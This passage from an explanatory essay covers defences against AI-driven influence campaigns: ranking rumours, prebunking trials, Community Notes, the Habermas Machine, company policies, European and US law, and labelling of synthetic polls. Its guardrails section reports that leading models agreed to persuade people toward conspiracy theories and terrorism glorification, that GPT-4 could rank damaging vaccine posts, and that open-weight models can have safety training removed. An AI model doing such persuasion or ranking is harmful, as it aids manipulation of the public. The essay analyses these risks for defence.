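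However, Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. Newer chatbots have also proved more persuasive in conversation than the systems considered in the 2023 essay. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

Their case is strongest against the claim that more false content will change many minds. It partly applies to synthetic consensus too, because a fake majority has no influence if nobody sees it. But a swarm can fake a majority without stating anything false, so a reader who checks every claim could still misjudge how many people agree with it. The argument about attention hardly applies to surveys or political decisions. A false answer can distort a survey even if nobody reads it, and a misleading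 simulation may affect a political decision by convincing a single minister.

Several measurements could help to settle the dispute.

| Measurement | Would support Schroeder and colleagues | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Who interacts with a swarm after investigators find one | Many ordinary users in different communities | Mostly a few committed partisans, as in 2016 |
| What people think others believe | Estimates move towards the swarm's position where it is active | Estimates match those in similar communities without a swarm |
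| Opt-in surveys compared with random-sample surveys | The gap grows, and the suspect answers are coherent | The gap stays stable, and human fraud explains most of it |
| Reactions to genuine petitions and protests | More people dismiss them as artificial | Belief in them stays about the same |

Investigators may never find the most successful swarms, so the absence of known cases would be weak evidence for the sceptics. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by using random-sample surveys to ask people both what they believe and what they think most others believe. If people's estimates of others' beliefs became less accurate across a whole country, something would be distorting them, even if nobody had found a swarm. Researchers could not tell from the surveys whether the cause was a swarm, a partisan newspaper or a synthetic poll.

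## How can a society defend itself?

The predictions that help a propagandist choose a message could also help a health agency decide which rumour to answer first. Suppose the agency hears 100 rumours in a month and has time to answer five. Suppose also that five of the 100 will do half of the harm. If the agency picks at random, the rumours it answers will account for about 5% of the harm on average. If a model helps it include three of the worst five, the five it answers will account for about 31%.

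### Which claims to answer first

*Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari et al., 2026) tested whether models could rank false claims made during disasters. An AI agent extracted 1,471 false claims from Reddit posts about two hurricanes in 2024 and the 2025 California wildfires, and people rated a sample of 600 for how believable and how harmful they were. For example, the claim that survivors must repay $750 in federal aid is believable and could stop people from applying, while the claim that hurricanes get their names at random does little harm. Language models matched the human ratings much better than older text classifiers did, especially after seeing examples of rated claims.

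But the ratings are people's judgments about harm, not records of who believed a claim or went without aid. A model could match the ratings closely and still be wrong about what survivors would do.

A ministry also needs to know how many people will see a claim. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes a study that combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US Facebook users. By this estimate, vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did.

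In an invented example, a false story puts off 2% of its 1 million readers, or 20,000 people, while an accurate but alarming story puts off 0.5% of its 100 million readers, or 500,000 people. The sociologist Duncan Watts helped run the Music Lab experiment and was a senior author of the Facebook study. He says in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* that earlier research had largely overlooked information that is "merely biased". A system that detects only false claims would also miss such information.

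Fact-checkers' archives could make this worse if developers use them to train forecasting models. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that fact-checkers choose claims they consider worth checking and don't publish every investigation, so their published work over-represents clear falsehoods. A model trained on it would have few examples of stories that are accurate but misleading.

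No published field test seems to have compared an agency's usual practice with using a language model to choose which rumours to answer. The Facebook study comes closest to showing that such forecasts would be useful, but it estimated past effects on intentions and needed data about who saw what, which few health agencies have.

### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation before they meet it. If the warning covers a general technique, nobody has to predict the exact rumour. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and conspiracy theories tended to come with fear and invented facts. The researchers turned these patterns into a briefing and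 added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false.

They tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini playing 50 US adults, and on 749 real adults whom they randomly assigned to different briefings. The simulated and real adults rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7. The score was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones, so a higher score means better judgment. The table shows the change compared with no briefing.

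| Briefing | Simulated adults | Real adults |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion strategies plus reminder | +1.29 | +0.23 |
| Reminder alone | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 0.00 | +0.12 |

None of the differences among real adults was statistically significant. An agency that pretested the three briefings on the simulated adults would have chosen the one that also did best among real people, but it would have expected more than five times the benefit that real people got. The real adults had less room to improve, which may explain part of this gap. Without a briefing, they would rank a true claim above a false one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the simulated adults.

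The full briefing helped real people more with unfamiliar claims, where it raised the score by 0.42 points (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80). That is encouraging, because prebunking is meant for new claims. The briefing did not make people more doubtful of true claims, and the reminder may help prevent that. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the adults and received the strategies without the reminder, the simulated adults judged claims worse because they believed true ones less.

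In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested a 19-second prebunking video about fearmongering in an Instagram campaign aimed at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. In a one-question poll, 59.6% of treated users recognised emotional manipulation in a made-up headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

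These figures are based on 806 answers to the first poll. To get 403 from each group, the researchers had to target 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treated group, all of whom had watched at least half of the video. The treated users were about four times as likely to answer, and they were probably more interested in the subject. Instagram also didn't allow full random assignment. Some of the gap could come from differences in who answered, which would explain why it didn't shrink in five months as well as a lasting effect of the video would.

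It is also easier for people to recognise a trick when asked about it than to resist it while scrolling. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two campaigns on Twitter, now X, using a similar prebunking video and a control video. The campaigns were aimed at 967,640 users, most of whom followed accounts that had posted misinformation. The prebunking video made no meaningful difference to what people posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the posts with links led to unreliable sites in both groups.

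However, only about 7.5% of the users on the researchers' lists saw a video. If the prebunking video had cut sharing of unreliable links by 10% among its viewers, the whole group's average would have fallen by less than 1%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the video was ineffective or too few people saw it. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found statistically significant effects in opposite directions when they analysed different periods, from one hour to several days. Researchers who report only one period could easily mistake noise for evidence that a video worked.

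*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) avoided the exposure problem with a simulated feed where 3,832 real participants could not skip the video. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when every post in the feed had been invented for that lesson. The effect on sharing disappeared when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts with other kinds of manipulation.

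Prebunking videos can probably teach people to name a trick, but there is little evidence that they change what people share. The Instagram campaign paid $8.25 per thousand views, so even a small effect could be worth the cost. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says researchers have done too little testing outside North America and Western Europe.

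### Rehearsing a response

Defenders can practise on simulated societies before a campaign begins. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) describes a simulated election, run in three versions, among AI agents on a copy of the social network Mastodon. The researchers repeatedly surveyed the agents about polarisation and misinformation. IO Factory supports similar exercises about influence campaigns.

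Research here is limited to simulations. No published study seems to compare how rehearsed and unrehearsed teams perform during a real campaign. Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how AI swarms behave, because defenders cannot see how real swarms make decisions. But if a simulated swarm differs from real ones, a detector trained on it could learn to catch only simulated swarms.

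A rehearsal can be useful even if its agents are unrealistic. It could show that a ministry needs four signatures and two days to publish a correction, and the ministry could fix that without knowing exactly how fast a rumour would spread.

### Detecting coordination

Platforms can look for suspiciously similar accounts without deciding what is true. But even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many people, because most accounts are genuine. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1 million accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It flags 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are fake. Genuine users can also look coordinated, as when protesters post the same slogan at the same time. Flags are therefore better used to select accounts for an investigator to examine than to delete accounts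 automatically.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors all the time and let outsiders audit them. They also propose several other measures.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optional "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts | Users decide what to see | Coordinated false reports could hide genuine posts |
| Stronger proof that a real person controls an account | Fake accounts become more expensive | People without identity documents, and dissidents who need anonymity, could lose out |
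| Clearly labelled AI agents that answer a detected campaign | Corrections arrive quickly | A government could use them against its critics |
| An international "AI Influence Observatory" | Researchers and governments share evidence | It could publish findings but not punish anyone |
| No advertising revenue from fake engagement | Manipulation becomes less profitable | States that spend money for political reasons may not care |

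The article doesn't test any of these proposals. Some would work mainly by raising costs. A monthly fee of $1 per account would cost an ordinary user $12 a year and an operator with 10,000 accounts $120,000. That could ruin a small business selling fake followers, but a government could easily afford it.

Platforms may be reluctant to act because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest enforcing the rules through app stores and advertising markets. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms they dislike.

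### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. A simple vote would favour whichever political camp had more raters, so the system uses a statistical model:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model learns all these quantities from the ratings, without data on which party anyone supports. It shows a note if the helpfulness term is high enough after the last term has accounted for people's tendency to approve of notes from their own side.

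Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones approve of Note A, while 70% of each group approves of Note B. Note A wins a simple vote by 80 to 70. If both groups counted equally, Note A would have 50% approval and Note B 70%. The model makes roughly this adjustment. It finds a division in people's behaviour and uses it to identify what both sides accept.

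In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the sharing happens before the note arrives (1 − 12/46).

The great majority of proposed notes never appear, because too few raters from different camps approve of them. This protects readers from partisan notes, but it also means that notes are least likely to appear on the most divisive subjects. In 2025 X began allowing AI to draft notes for humans to rate. This could shorten the delay, provided raters don't trust a note just because it is fluently written.

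### The Habermas Machine

Other systems are designed to find agreement rather than correct falsehoods. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens reach agreement through discussion.

Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the group's views. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

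In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together during the discussion. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as to the majority's view, whereas synthetic respondents tend to leave minorities out.

The second model works somewhat like a set of digital twins, but real people see the result and can reject it. If the model is wrong about a member, that member's criticism can correct the mistake in the next round. A party that tested a policy only on simulated voters would have no such check.

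A preference of 56% is a modest lead. The system didn't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a false statement. The participants had volunteered to discuss policy with strangers, and the results don't show whether hostile groups would accept the process when they had something to lose. Those groups would also have to trust whoever ran the mediator, because its wording could favour one side.

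### Second-order guardrails

AI companies train their models to refuse to write many kinds of harmful material. A second-order guardrail would also stop a model from ranking, testing or improving harmful messages that someone else has written. The vaccine-message test is a good reason to want one, since GPT-4 could pick out damaging posts that it might have refused to write.

Existing guardrails are incomplete. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models agreed to try to persuade people on subjects from conspiracy theories to the glorification of terrorism.

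Ranking is harder to restrict than writing, because a health agency and a propagandist would ask the model the same question. Refusing both would deny the agency a useful tool, but answering both would fail to stop the propagandist.

A company could allow such rankings only for organisations whose identity it has checked. That might keep out casual propagandists, but it would favour large agencies over small charities, and a government that passes the check may run a propaganda office as well as a health ministry. The company could also set stricter rules for improving a rumour than for ranking it. An agency needs to know which rumour is most dangerous but seldom needs a more persuasive version, so refusing to write one would hinder honest users less than refusing to rank.

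None of this would stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can remove its safety training. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that such models also predicted experimental results well, so a commercial service that refuses to answer can delay or inconvenience a capable propagandist but can't prevent them from getting these predictions.

### The companies' rules

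OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken different approaches to persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that it tests new models for under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and election interference.

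Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. The category covers models that could be misused to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google's rules for users separately forbid misleading claims about democratic processes.

Anthropic relaxed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content in September 2025. It began to allow ordinary political writing and policy research but still prohibited deception and voter targeting.

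Anthropic's ban on voter targeting comes closest to a rule about modelling an audience, but it would not obviously cover someone who ranked messages for a whole country without targeting anyone. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is broader but hard to apply, because OpenAI would need to know what a customer planned to do with the model's answers. Verasight used an OpenAI model to simulate Senate voters for research, and a campaign could run the same simulation to choose its ads.

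### Laws about data and laws about conduct

Many legal protections against political manipulation date from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was about personal data. But a simulated population may contain no personal data. For example, a party could invent 10,000 voters from published census totals, test versions of a housing message on them, and put the winning version on billboards. It would not have used any real voter's record to choose or deliver the message.

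| European rule | When it applies | Does it cover the party's simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Someone processes data about an identifiable person | Probably not |
| Political advertising regulation, on targeting | Someone uses personal data to target political ads online | No |
| The same regulation, on transparency | Someone publishes a political ad | No, but it covers the ad |
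| AI Act's ban on manipulation | An AI system uses manipulative techniques that seriously distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, on systemic risks | A very large platform or search engine creates or spreads the risk | No, but it may cover a later online campaign |

Laws that regulate personal data mostly don't cover a population model that holds none. They do apply if the party builds digital twins from interviews with real voters, because it is then processing personal data, and European law gives political opinions special protection. Language models fall in between. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. The American Association for Public Opinion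 Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, warns in its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) that AI makes it easier to identify people in data with the names removed.

The political advertising regulation has applied in full since October 2025. It requires a political ad to show who paid for it, and allows online targeting with personal data only if people have given that data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political ads. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU. This removed some microtargeting, but it also removed a visible, labelled form of campaigning and left ordinary unpaid posts in place.

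The AI Act applies whether or not a system uses personal data, but it allows ordinary persuasion. It also classifies AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, except for systems whose output voters don't directly see, such as tools that help organise a campaign. This exemption wouldn't cover a chatbot that argues with voters, but it would arguably cover a simulator that ranks ads for campaign staff, since voters see the ad but not the ranking.

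Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The duty applies however a campaign chose its message, which makes it more useful against synthetic consensus than a privacy rule would be. The Act also gives researchers rights to access platform data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

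The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is a plan, not a law. It includes a centre where EU countries can share information about manipulation, a network of fact-checkers, and a protocol for responding to large online incidents. These measures could speed up a joint response, but they create few new powers.

The United States has no federal law governing the use of AI in elections, as Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. More than half the states have laws about election deepfakes, but deepfakes are a different problem from private forecasts of how voters will react to an ordinary video. Constitutional protection for political speech also limits what legislators can ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it restricted speech too broadly.

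A ban on modelling the public would probably be a mistake, even where such a ban was legal, because pollsters, health agencies and social scientists also model the public. Rules about deception, hidden sponsors and fake accounts cover what a campaign does to people, whether it chose its message using personal data, simulated voters or a guess.

### Labelling synthetic polls

Even without a propagandist, a simulation can mislead the public if a newspaper reports it as a poll. In June 2026 AAPOR members changed their code of ethics to deal with this. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data.

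Researchers who use synthetic responses must explain how they generated them. If they mix simulated and real people, they must tell readers so and report how many human responses they collected. They must also disclose what they used AI for and how humans checked the results, or say that they don't know.

Under these rules, readers could have seen immediately that almost a quarter of the respondents in the Public Sentiment Institute's mixed sample were not real people. Such samples may become common. 50+1 notes that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine synthetic and human panels on one platform.

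A reader who learns from a disclosure that a poll's sample is synthetic still can't tell whether the results are off by 2 points or 13. AAPOR's requirement to describe how humans validated the AI's work helps somewhat, but a comparison with real answers to similar questions would help more. AAPOR also can't force outsiders to follow its code, and a firm willing to invent a poll would be willing to lie about its method. The code is more useful to honest pollsters and to editors and aggregators who need a clear reason to reject a poll.

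### Attack and defence

Attackers have several advantages. They choose when a campaign begins, while defenders have to notice it, check the facts and often get permission to reply. A propagandist can try 20 rumours and keep the one that spreads, but a health agency that publishes one false correction may lose the public's trust. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest campaigners can't use deception or impersonation.

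Defenders are also poorly coordinated. Bode and Groome describe a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials, many of whom lack the access, time or skills to use AI well. In 2025, the US federal government closed several offices that dealt with foreign influence, so local officials have fewer people to ask.

Neither attackers nor defenders automatically have better data. Platforms know what users saw and did, but outside propagandists and health agencies usually don't. A propagandist may see only how often people share a post, while a health ministry may have vaccination records, which show what people actually did. An insider at a platform, or a government that controls one, would have a large advantage over both.

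The two sides also face different standards of proof. A company selling influence only has to convince its client, while a public agency has to justify spending taxpayers' money and show that its warnings don't make people distrust accurate news. These requirements slow the agency down, but they also force it to find out what works.

An agency with good records can test its messages at a reasonable scale. Detecting a rise in vaccination from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 people per group by the usual formula (2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.01²). A ministry that sends reminder letters to millions of people could randomly assign two messages, one chosen by a model and one by its staff, and count the vaccinations in its own records. A propagandist who wanted to discourage the same people would rarely have access to those records.
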